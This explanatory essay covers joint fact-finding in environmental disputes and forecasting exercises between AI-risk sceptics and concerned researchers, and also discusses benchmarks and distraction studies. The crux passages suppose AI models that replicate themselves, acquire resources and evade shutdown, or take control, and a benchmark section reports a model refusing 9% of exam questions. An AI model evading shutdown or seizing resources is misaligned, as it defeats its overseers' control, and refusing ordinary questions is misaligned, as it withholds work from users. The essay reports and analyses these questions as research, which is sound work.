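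The EPA and car makers jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which partly addresses the worry that funders will influence research. The two funders often want different things from a study of pollution, so if a result were slanted towards one, the other would probably complain. The institute has also continued to publish results that its industrial funders are unlikely to welcome. The Renewable Natural Resources Foundation's *New U.S. Study Reports Health Effects at Air Pollution Levels Below Current* (2022) reports that an institute study of 68.5 million older Americans found a higher risk of death even where pollution was below the legal limit. But joint funding balances only the funders' interests, so if both preferred to leave a question unstudied, neither would have a reason to object.

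### The Energy Modeling Forum

In some disputes, each side has built a model and the models give different answers. Stanford University set up the Energy Modeling Forum in 1976, after the first oil crisis, to deal with such cases. Huntington, Weyant and Sweeney (1982), in *Modeling for insights, not numbers*, explain that officials were receiving masses of detailed projections from computer models, and that preoccupation with these numbers had made the models less useful for policy.

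For each topic, the forum brings together modellers and people who use their results, from government, companies and universities. They agree on a set of scenarios, and each team runs them on its own model. Suppose one team predicts that a carbon tax will be ruinous and another that it will cost little, partly because the first assumed a higher price for natural gas. Running both models with the same gas price will remove that part of the difference. Whatever remains must come from how the models work, such as how easily factories can switch fuels in each model. The teams can then argue about fuel switching, for which there may be evidence, instead of about the tax as a whole.

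The forum's first study examined how much an energy shortage would harm the economy in the long run. In *Model Evaluation for Policy Insights*, Huntington (2021) recalls that the answer depended heavily on how readily businesses could replace energy with inputs such as labour or better equipment. The group used a simple model to draw a curve showing how the damage changed with this factor, then plotted the complicated models against it, so an official could see why two models disagreed without fully understanding either.

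Participants did change some of their views. Some government analysts revised the figure they used for how strongly energy demand responds to price after discussing it with others at the forum. In a later study, US government economists learned that their model's estimate of the cost of cutting greenhouse gases was close to the average of ten models, and so not suspiciously low. This was closer to reinforcing a belief than changing one, though it gave the economists a good answer to anyone who accused them of picking a convenient model. Huntington works at the forum and relies partly on informal comments from participants, so these examples don't show how common such changes were.

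The Energy Modeling Forum aims to explain why experts disagree, not to bring them to a consensus. This makes it easier to take part, since nobody has to sign a conclusion they reject, but a study can end without resolving the disagreement. Ten models that produce the same result may share a mistake, and comparing them won't reveal it. Researchers can test models against what happened in the past, but Huntington thinks each team should do this on its own, because in a group they would compete to match the known answer. He also warns that models have become so complex that it is now much harder to tell why they differ.

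Common scenarios help even less when the difference comes from values. An American government group, separate from the forum, ran three models on standard scenarios to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage from additional emissions, expressed in money. The result was controversial partly because it depended on the discount rate, which determines how much less a harm counts if it happens later. Giving every model the same rate makes the results comparable but cannot show that the rate is right.

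Companies also help frame the forum's questions. This keeps the studies practical, but a company that can influence which question the teams ask may not need to influence the answer. In full joint fact-finding, its opponents would have an equal say in choosing the question.

### Pesticides on Kauai

On the Hawaiian island of Kauai, a joint study lost one side's support before it was finished. Residents feared that companies growing genetically modified seed were harming their health with pesticides. After a court struck down a county law on the matter, the county and the state agriculture department hired a mediator to run a joint fact-finding group. The group's task, as quoted in Giarman's *Kaua‘i’s Pesticide Debate* (2016), was to find out whether there were "detectable and measurable" effects on health or the environment.

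In March 2016 the group published a draft. The group had found no statistically significant evidence of harm, but said missing data on pesticide use and health had hindered the analysis. It also recommended buffer zones around fields and compulsory disclosure of what companies sprayed, which activists had wanted for years. According to Civil Beat's *Seed Industry Reps Quit Kauai Pesticide Fact Finding Group* (2016), the two members who worked for seed companies then resigned. One wrote that the process had been "biased and conducted with an unscientific agenda". Eighteen environmental organisations called the draft excellent.

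The industry's members left even though the main factual finding was fairly favourable to their employers. In their letters, they attacked the group's handling of evidence, and they may have been right about that. But the recommendations probably made the dispute worse, because they added a policy judgement to a factual finding. The group could consistently report no clear evidence of harm and still call for stricter rules on companies, but only by judging that missing data justify caution. If it had published its findings first and left recommendations for later, the industry's members would at least have had to say which facts they rejected. Each side could find support in the final report for what it already thought. The state agriculture department, for example, welcomed it for dispelling claims that companies were "drenching" the island with pesticides, according to Civil Beat's *Pesticides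 in Hawaii* (2016).

### Salmon in the Columbia River

A joint study can also go well but have little influence on the decision. In the early 1990s, agencies in the Pacific Northwest disagreed about why salmon in the Snake River were disappearing, and especially about how much to blame the dams. They had three rival sets of models, whose assumptions generally reflected the sponsoring agency's preferred policy. In 1995 the National Marine Fisheries Service, which had to decide how the dams should operate, created a joint project called PATH. About 30 scientists from a dozen agencies took part, along with independent scientists and facilitators.

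Marmorek and Peters, who facilitated the project, report in *Finding a PATH toward Scientific Collaboration* (2001) that personal attacks gradually gave way to arguments about evidence. The scientists combined their models into one and varied the disputed assumptions to see which mattered. They had argued fiercely about how many young salmon survived the journey past the dams, but this number made little difference to survival over the whole life of the fish. The important uncertainty was why salmon died later, in the estuary and the ocean. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of the larger dispute, and this number was not one. Finding this out saved the scientists many more hours of argument about it.

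But the Fisheries Service did not accept PATH's main conclusions. PATH's results generally favoured lowering the water behind four dams so that the river could flow naturally. In December 2000 the service decided to leave the dams operating much as before, relying almost entirely on analyses by its own science centre in Seattle. Marmorek and Peters think that the service was reluctant to depend on a process it couldn't control and faced political pressure to avoid the decision. They also blame PATH for failing to involve the centre's senior scientists and for writing reports that few officials could follow.

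There may also have been a scientific reason. Columbia Basin Bulletin's *ISAB Prefers NMFS New Model Over PATH* reports that an independent scientific board reviewed the methods and seemed to favour the approach the service's own scientists were developing. An agency that sets aside a joint study is not necessarily ignoring the evidence, but Karl and colleagues' written promise would at least have required it to explain why.

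PATH took almost five years, cost $7 million and usually delivered its results several months late. Much of the delay came from the features that built trust, such as four levels of review and agreement on the exact wording of summaries. Joint studies can be much quicker when the question is narrow. In a dispute over how much water California's farms could save, five scientists met for two and a half days in 1998 and produced a report that became the basis for a new programme. Preparing for the meeting took longer, because the opposing groups helped to choose the scientists and frame the questions.

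The Fisheries Service faced about half a dozen lawsuits in 1993 and 1994, but none of the participating agencies sued it while PATH was running. Marmorek and Peters regard this as a benefit of working together, though some of the agencies may have been waiting for results they hoped to use in court.

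## What happened when people who disagree about AI risk argued under agreed rules?

Joint fact-finding requires something to measure. Opponents could count salmon or re-examine health records, but nobody can yet gather data on whether AI will cause a catastrophe later this century. In an adversarial collaboration, people who expect different results design a study together and agree beforehand on what evidence should change their minds. Researchers have adapted this method to AI risk by asking opponents to name events in the next few years that would make them more or less worried.

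### The 2023 forecasting exercise

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with very accurate records on shorter-term questions, estimated the likelihood of various threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, particularly about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk.

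The institute therefore ran a more intensive exercise in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The organisers recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned participants. The organisers also looked for collaborative people, so the group was friendlier than a random sample of each side.

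The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population or the world economy tiny for at least a million years.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for the cruxes of their disagreement. Moderators guided most calls and stepped in when discussion on the project's online forum became combative. The sceptics also read essays on AI risk, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with experts on it. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. Because only the sceptics had this extra preparation, the exercise was a better test of whether the case for AI risk persuades sceptics than of whether sceptics can persuade concerned participants.

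### Did anyone change their mind?

The two groups ended almost as far apart as they began:

| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI risk, which they had learned from the news rather than from the sceptics. GPT-4 had just come out, and one participant went from 60% to 30% partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely.

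A few changes look more like cross-coalition learning. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after the project's discussions and forecasting questions led them to give more weight to futures in which AI takes control without wiping people out. One sceptic raised their forecast after discussing whether AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek power, then lowered it again because regulation might slow AI down. Some of the other sceptics raised their forecasts and some lowered them. The final forecasts came only two months after the first, so they cannot show whether any of these changes lasted.

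Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the gap. At the end, they asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and each group's summary of its opponents' arguments mostly matched the opponents' own. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project pointed out one important omission. The concerned group's list began with the argument that humanity will survive only if many things go right. The sceptics left this out, although they often argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong. They may have understood their opponents' individual points better than the assumption behind them.

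Adversarial collaborations often end without a clear change of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, researchers asked scholars who had taken part in such collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% gave a more complicated answer, such as that each theory had evolved a little. Those scholars had new studies to learn from, whereas the people arguing about AI would have to wait until 2030 for most of their evidence.

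### How a crux works

An example with invented numbers shows why that evidence might not bring them together. Suppose a sceptic and a concerned person are waiting to hear whether a test will show that AI models can copy themselves and avoid being shut down:

| | Sceptic | Concerned person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the test shows this | 5% | 40% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 1% | 35% | 34 points |
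| Chance of catastrophe if it does not | 0.05% | 10% | about 10 points |
| Chance of catastrophe overall | about 0.1% | 20% | about 20 points |

Each person's overall forecast is an average of the two possibilities, weighted by how likely they think each one is:

*overall chance* = (*chance the crux comes true* × *catastrophe if true*) + (*chance it does not* × *catastrophe if not*)

For the sceptic, this is 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 0.05%, or about 0.1%. For the concerned person, it is 0.40 × 35% + 0.60 × 10%, or 20%.

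If the test shows that models have these abilities, the two people will agree on a fact they used to dispute and both will be more worried, but the gap between their forecasts will grow from 20 points to 34. The concerned person's forecast will rise by 15 points because they already thought such abilities could easily lead to disaster, while the sceptic's will rise by less than one because they think many other things would still have to go wrong. Settling a fact can widen a dispute when the fact is only one step in a longer argument and people disagree about the later steps.

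Whether the dispute has widened also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The sceptic's forecast has risen tenfold while the concerned person's has less than doubled, so the ratio between them has fallen from about 200 to 35. If the test had found nothing, the gap would have halved to 10 points but the ratio would still be about 200. Ratios can matter in practice. One of the real sceptics in the 2023 exercise wrote that a 1% risk would be high. Someone who moved from 0.1% to 1% might therefore well support new safety rules, even though their gap with the concerned person had grown in points.

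Before the test, the sceptic thinks it will probably find nothing, so they expect the concerned person's forecast to fall to about 11% on average. The concerned person expects the sceptic's forecast to rise, but only to about 0.4% on average. Neither expects their own forecast to rise or fall on average, because it already accounts for both possible results.

### The strongest cruxes

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues turned the most promising into questions, nearly all about events that might happen by early 2030. They asked forecasters to spend ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. For each question, forecasters estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the implied probability of a catastrophe if the event did not happen.

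The question most likely to bring opponents closer was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown. This is similar to the question in the invented example. Some version of the METR question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

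Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair. The sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR reported these abilities, the gap would grow to 30.3 points, and if it did not, the gap would shrink to 19.2. The sceptic thought such a report was 15% likely and the concerned participant thought it was 31.5% likely, which the researchers combined into about 22%. Weighting the two gaps by that figure gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, a reduction of one point. Rosenberg and colleagues measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and put the reduction at 1.2 points, or about 5% of the gap.

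The best crux they found would therefore leave about 95% of this pair's disagreement in place, on average. Here are the median forecasts for that question and four others:

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Catastrophe if yes / if no: concerned | Catastrophe if yes / if no: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group reports the abilities above | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
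| At least three of five named AI safety researchers say they have halved their estimate of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers declare war on each other and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

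Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row need not fit together as one person's would.

For each group, the most informative question about the years before 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The median concerned participant would become far less worried if the safety researchers changed their minds, while the median sceptic's view would not change at all. One sceptic said that these researchers seemed to think very differently and had not been convincing so far, so a change in their opinion would not necessarily be a reason to follow them. The sceptics probably trusted superforecasters to change their minds only in response to good evidence, and did not trust the safety researchers as much to do the same.

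As a result, this question would probably drive the groups further apart. If the safety researchers kept their estimates, which both groups expected, the concerned group would become more worried and most sceptics would not change their views. A forum in which each coalition relies on its own experts could have the same problem, because an announcement that one side finds decisive may have no effect on the other.

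People can also disagree about whether an event is good or bad news. The organisers asked whether a year of worldwide economic growth above 15% by 2070 would make a catastrophe more or less likely. Ten participants said more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was close. Both groups were split, so learning whether the growth happened might change who disagrees with whom without settling the dispute.

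Some popular topics turned out to be weak cruxes. In both groups, the median participant would not change their forecast based on whether the US government required AI testing before release or whether AI risk became a partisan issue.

At least one of the questions, the one on mathematics, now seems to have an answer. It covered the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Both groups had thought such a result unlikely by 2030, though the sceptics had thought it more likely than the other group had. Neither had expected it to matter much for the risk of catastrophe, so if they were right about their own reactions,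 the proof would leave their dispute almost unchanged.

There is good reason to doubt that people can predict their own reactions, though. The organisers asked twice about a pair of escalating AI disasters that would kill many people or cause enormous damage. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe after such disasters at 37%. In the hour-long version it was 17%, which was below their initial forecast. Concerned participants also often said that particular AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, yet several lowered them when governments began to pay attention. A list of cruxes is therefore best treated as guesses about what would change people's minds. Rosenberg and colleagues also acknowledge that they had too few participants to rank many of the questions reliably.

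### What the cruxes left unexplained

Arithmetic partly explains why the cruxes had so little effect. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or above, because a higher chance would already push their current forecast above 0.1%. A confident sceptic will therefore expect most evidence to leave their forecast roughly unchanged.

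Much of the remaining disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work, with the concerned group putting the probability at 88% and the sceptics at 90%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would develop more slowly than software, and that society might choose not to use the most powerful systems.

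The two groups were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including huge falls in population or wellbeing. The concerned group put the total risk at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. The concerned group placed most of this risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over later centuries. The label "sceptic" can therefore be misleading, and several sceptics objected that they were concerned about AI too.

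The groups also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. Sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly and that long theoretical arguments about the future have a poor record. The concerned replied that past trends are a weak guide to something unprecedented, and that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as a difference in worldview. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested a simpler explanation, that anyone predicting a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, whereas a sceptic can rely on history. Researchers could test which explanation is right by checking whether the same people trust long arguments on subjects other than AI.

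### *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*

A less formal exercise in 2025 began with two widely read texts published that April. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which companies automate AI research and AI soon surpasses people at almost everything. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor, who had criticised the 2023 pause letter, argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

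In July 2025, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. They looked for questions about the near future on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote the first draft of *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. He revised it with Kapoor, Narayanan, Larsen and Larsen's *AI 2027* co-authors Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland until they all accepted it.

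The article sets out eleven points of agreement, many of them about "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. The authors also explain where they still differ:

| Subject | What they agree on | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI | AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | How much high scores reveal about AI's ability to do real jobs |
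| Strong AGI | It would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade | Whether it is likely to arrive that soon |
| Automated AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether automation would cause an explosion in AI's abilities or run into limits outside the laboratory |
| Making AI share human goals | Nobody has solved this, so people should treat every system as possibly unsafe | Whether other safeguards would still work on AI far more capable than people |

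They also support several policies, including outside audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

Some of this agreement is weaker than it looks. If strong AGI can by definition do almost any job better than a person, few people would call it normal, however likely they think it is. Several of the shared predictions are only about what is possible. For example, neither side would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029, but they could give that outcome very different odds.

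All six made one firmer prediction that already looks doubtful, which was that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematical problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). If mathematics counts as science, both sides were wrong about this.

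Asterisk's article doesn't report that the talks changed anyone's views about AI. After April 2025, the three *AI 2027* authors pushed back their median dates for strong AGI: Kokotajlo from 2028 to 2030, Lifland from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen from 2031 to 2033. But they attributed this to events and to improvements in their forecasting model. The participants' surprise at the workshop suggests that they had overestimated how much they disagreed about the next few years. Correcting that mistake could make later discussions easier, though it would teach them about their opponents' views rather than about AI.

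Compromise on the longer term would be much harder, because a date halfway between the two forecasts would not follow from either theory. Narayanan and Kapoor think that strong AGI depends on an AI system's surroundings as well as the system itself, and that developers could build it only through slow feedback from the real world. *AI 2027* argues that AI could speed up its own development once it automates research. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI arrives within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful, so they would have to replace it rather than adjust their forecast.

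In an earlier post that the article quotes, they had acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI began to improve itself. That is a useful crux because such self-improvement would be observable and would count against their view. The six authors are now working together on measures that could show which future is approaching. If they agree on these measures before the results come in, they will have a better test of whether either side learns than the article provides.

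### How far this applies to AI safety and AI ethics

Neither exercise was a debate between the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions. Most of the concerned participants in 2023 would fit in the safety coalition, but the organisers chose the sceptics for their low forecasts of extinction, not for any interest in discrimination or exploitation. Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to the ethics coalition, at least in their criticism of the pause letter, but they and the *AI 2027* team mainly discussed how fast AI would advance and how to control it. Their eleven points do not mention discrimination or the treatment of workers whose labour goes into AI.

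Liv Boeree shared an "anti-debate" in which Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball discussed whether government should regulate advanced AI. After an ordinary debate, each had to make the best case for the other's view, attack his own arguments and look for a solution that combined both views. The format could suit AI safety and AI ethics researchers, but this debate was about regulation and markets.

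To be a fair test of learning between the coalitions, the 2023 exercise would need different questions as well as different participants. Its main question was about a catastrophe by 2100, so the concerned group had to defend its central claim throughout, while the sceptics had no comparable claim of their own to defend. A more balanced exercise would include a question about present harms, such as how often a widely used hiring system rejects qualified applicants because of their race. The ethics researchers would then have to say in advance what result would make them less worried, and the safety researchers what result would make them more worried.

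## Which disputes over catastrophic risk and present harms can evidence settle?

Asking both coalitions for predictions would require questions that evidence can answer, but their usual accusations mix such questions with others. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Timnit Gebru, who had criticised the 2023 pause letter, called claims of existential risk overblown. She said company leaders were marketing "all-knowing" systems instead of discussing faulty and unreliable ones. She thought this had led to "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of its own regulation.

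Gebru could be right about some of these claims and wrong about others. A company might exaggerate what its products can do and still be building something dangerous. The answers to the five-question checklist based on the ACF's hypotheses differ from claim to claim, so it is best to assess each claim separately.

### Does talk of catastrophe draw attention from present harms?

Many critics say that talk of catastrophic AI risk distracts from present harms, or that it could. *Big bang, low bar* responds to a 2023 editorial in which the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI poses risks today. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for humanity's survival must not distract policymakers, though it accepted that nobody could rule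 out a catastrophe.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk draw people's attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 Americans and Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential threats from AI, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone similar across groups.

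Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. Here is how the ratings of people who read about existential threats differed from those of the control group:

| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier study | June study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
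| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests they ran, only the two changes in the top row and the +0.18 below them were still statistically significant. The one sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in June. The June study was larger but not an exact repeat, because participants rated every statement about each kind of risk, while earlier participants rated only one. In June, all groups considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

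Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, a more cautious claim than their title. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, goes further and states that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

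The experiments cannot show whether attention to catastrophic risk distracts institutions from present harms. Participants rated each risk on its own scale, so they could become more worried about everything at once. A legislature has limited time, so a committee that spends an hour on testimony about extinction has an hour less for wrongful arrests. A funder with a fixed budget faces the same tradeoff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

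Researchers could count hearings, grants and clauses in bills, but the coalitions would first have to agree on what counts as distraction. Interest in all aspects of AI grew after ChatGPT appeared, so funding for work on discrimination could rise in total while falling as a share, or rise less than it would have if nobody had mentioned extinction. To estimate that shortfall, researchers might compare similar legislatures that heard different witnesses, but legislators often choose witnesses because of what they already care about.

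Campaigners may also change their message in response to research on what works. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that campaign on or study the future of technology, argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action. Their evidence, including message tests, suggests that people become more concerned when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Safety groups that follow this advice will talk more about present harms, whatever their priorities, so someone who measured distraction by counting press releases might wrongly conclude that it had ended.

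### Are claims about AI capability hype?

Emily Bender told KQED that the technology "doesn't do what it's being sold to do". Researchers can test this claim once someone specifies the task. But Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also argues that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies. Test scores can't settle that, because someone can accept every result and still think the systems have too little in common to share a name.

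The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI developed a direct test of the first claim. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, mostly by buying samples of past work from the freelancers. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the same instructions and files as the freelancer. Three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's, and the majority decides.

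In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects. Some agents submitted corrupt files, or eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes. At that point, the index strongly supported Bender. It is also a good candidate for a measure both coalitions could accept, because a leading safety organisation helped make it and its first result favoured the sceptics.

The scores then rose quickly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in less than a year, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%. The best agent still fails on most projects, but the top success rate is more than 16 times what it was 13 months earlier. Some of the increase may come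 from changes in the later tests, in which the Center for AI Safety gave agents professional software, up to 24 hours for each project, and a second agent to criticise their work.

In September 2026, Gebru and Bender argued in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* that companies had exaggerated a series of AI achievements in hacking and mathematics. They said the hacking incidents mainly exposed poor security and the mathematical results were less original than they seemed. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought for more than 160 years, came two months later and would make it much harder to dismiss AI's mathematical results as unoriginal. But Gebru and Bender also object that phrases such as "runaway model" shift responsibility from a company to its product. The proof doesn't affect that objection, because a company can be responsible for its product however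 capable the product is.

A critic who thought in 2025 that agents could not do professional work can revise that belief without giving up much, because it is a secondary one. Greater capability may strengthen the case for protecting workers, which many in the ethics coalition already support. A safety advocate who said in 2025 that agents could already replace most freelancers would have had to make a similar concession at the time.

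Capability scores provide much less evidence about harm. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that involves dealing with clients or belonging to a team, so even a score of 100% would not mean that AI could replace every remote worker. Mazeika and colleagues also calculate how much less the same 240 projects would cost if clients used AI whenever it was good enough and cheaper. Clients would gain that saving at freelancers' expense, but the calculation does not measure how many clients actually switch or what happens to the freelancers. Researchers would need to follow people's earnings to find out.

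A low score also doesn't mean that a system is harmless. A face-recognition system can cause a wrongful arrest because it is unreliable, and a more accurate one might lead the police to search for more people. To assess harm, researchers have to study how people use a system and whether those it affects can challenge its mistakes. The two coalitions could therefore agree on every score and still disagree about which systems are dangerous.

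### Do tests measure what they claim to?

A test is valid if it measures what its makers say it measures. Both fields study faulty benchmarks, and each has noticed problems that would be useful for the other to know about.

On the ethics side, Timnit Gebru called her field "corporate-driven and sloppy" in an interview published in June (Satyanarayana, 2026, *Timnit Gebru*). She said that researchers often neglected basic practices, such as not testing a model on its training data, where it may already have seen the answers. She did not name a particular test in the passage, but any test can be checked for this problem. The Remote Labor Index, for instance, keeps 230 of its 240 projects private, which helps keep them out of training data. When a test's questions are public, outsiders usually have to rely on the developer to search its training data for them.

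The Center for AI Safety found a different problem when it tried to replace the index's human judges with an AI agent. Its researchers first adjusted the automated judge so that its pass rate for four earlier models roughly matched the human rate of 3.3%. They then tried it on two newer models:

| Model | Passed by human judges | Passed by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
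| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge ranked the AI models in almost the right order but greatly exaggerated how good the new ones were. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, though its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge could notice this only by opening the 3D model in design software, which AI agents still do badly. The Center for AI Safety therefore kept the human judges.

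An ethics researcher auditing hiring software could have the same problem. If they used a language model to check thousands of explanations for rejected applications, they might count fluent excuses as good reasons. Comparing a sample of the model's judgements with human ones would help, but the Center's experience suggests repeating the comparison whenever the software changes.

Safety researchers also know that a poor setup can make a model look less capable than it is. If a critic tries a chatbot once and it fails, the failure may be due more to the prompt than to the model. Gebru's complaint applies to the opposite mistake, in which a safety researcher treats a memorized answer as a sign of dangerous ability. Each coalition has a reason to look for errors that weaken the other's case, so together they would probably catch more than either would alone.

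Some popular measures rest on assumptions that fail outside a particular field. Analysts often measure a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person, which assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety says this assumption is accurate for coding but found that it did not hold on the Remote Labor Index, where success did not decline as projects got longer. Anyone who used the length of coding tasks to predict when AI will replace designers would need a separate argument that the measure applies to design.

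Researchers may also disagree about how to score a refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of academic knowledge. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top of several tests when another model answered the questions it refused, but much lower when testers counted refusals as failures. The right choice depends on the purpose. Someone studying what the model might do without its safeguards would not want to treat a refusal as inability, but a customer who needs an answer might want to count it as a failure. Publishing both scores would avoid most of this dispute.

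These problems suit the checklist unusually well. Researchers can reword questions, keep new ones secret or bring in human judges, and they often have an answer within weeks. Developers react by training models to do well on known tests, but evaluators can respond with new questions. Agreeing on what deserves testing is harder. An experiment can show whether a hiring test predicts job performance, but not whether performance matters more than equal treatment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh contrast narrow technical benchmarks with a broader, more critical approach to evaluation, and suggest that the two fields design evaluations together.

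### Do present harms build up into catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that present harms can lead to catastrophic ones. In what she calls decisive existential risk, a sudden, large event causes extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The usual example is a superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than people, that seizes resources to pursue a goal its makers specified badly. In accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes irreversible collapse.

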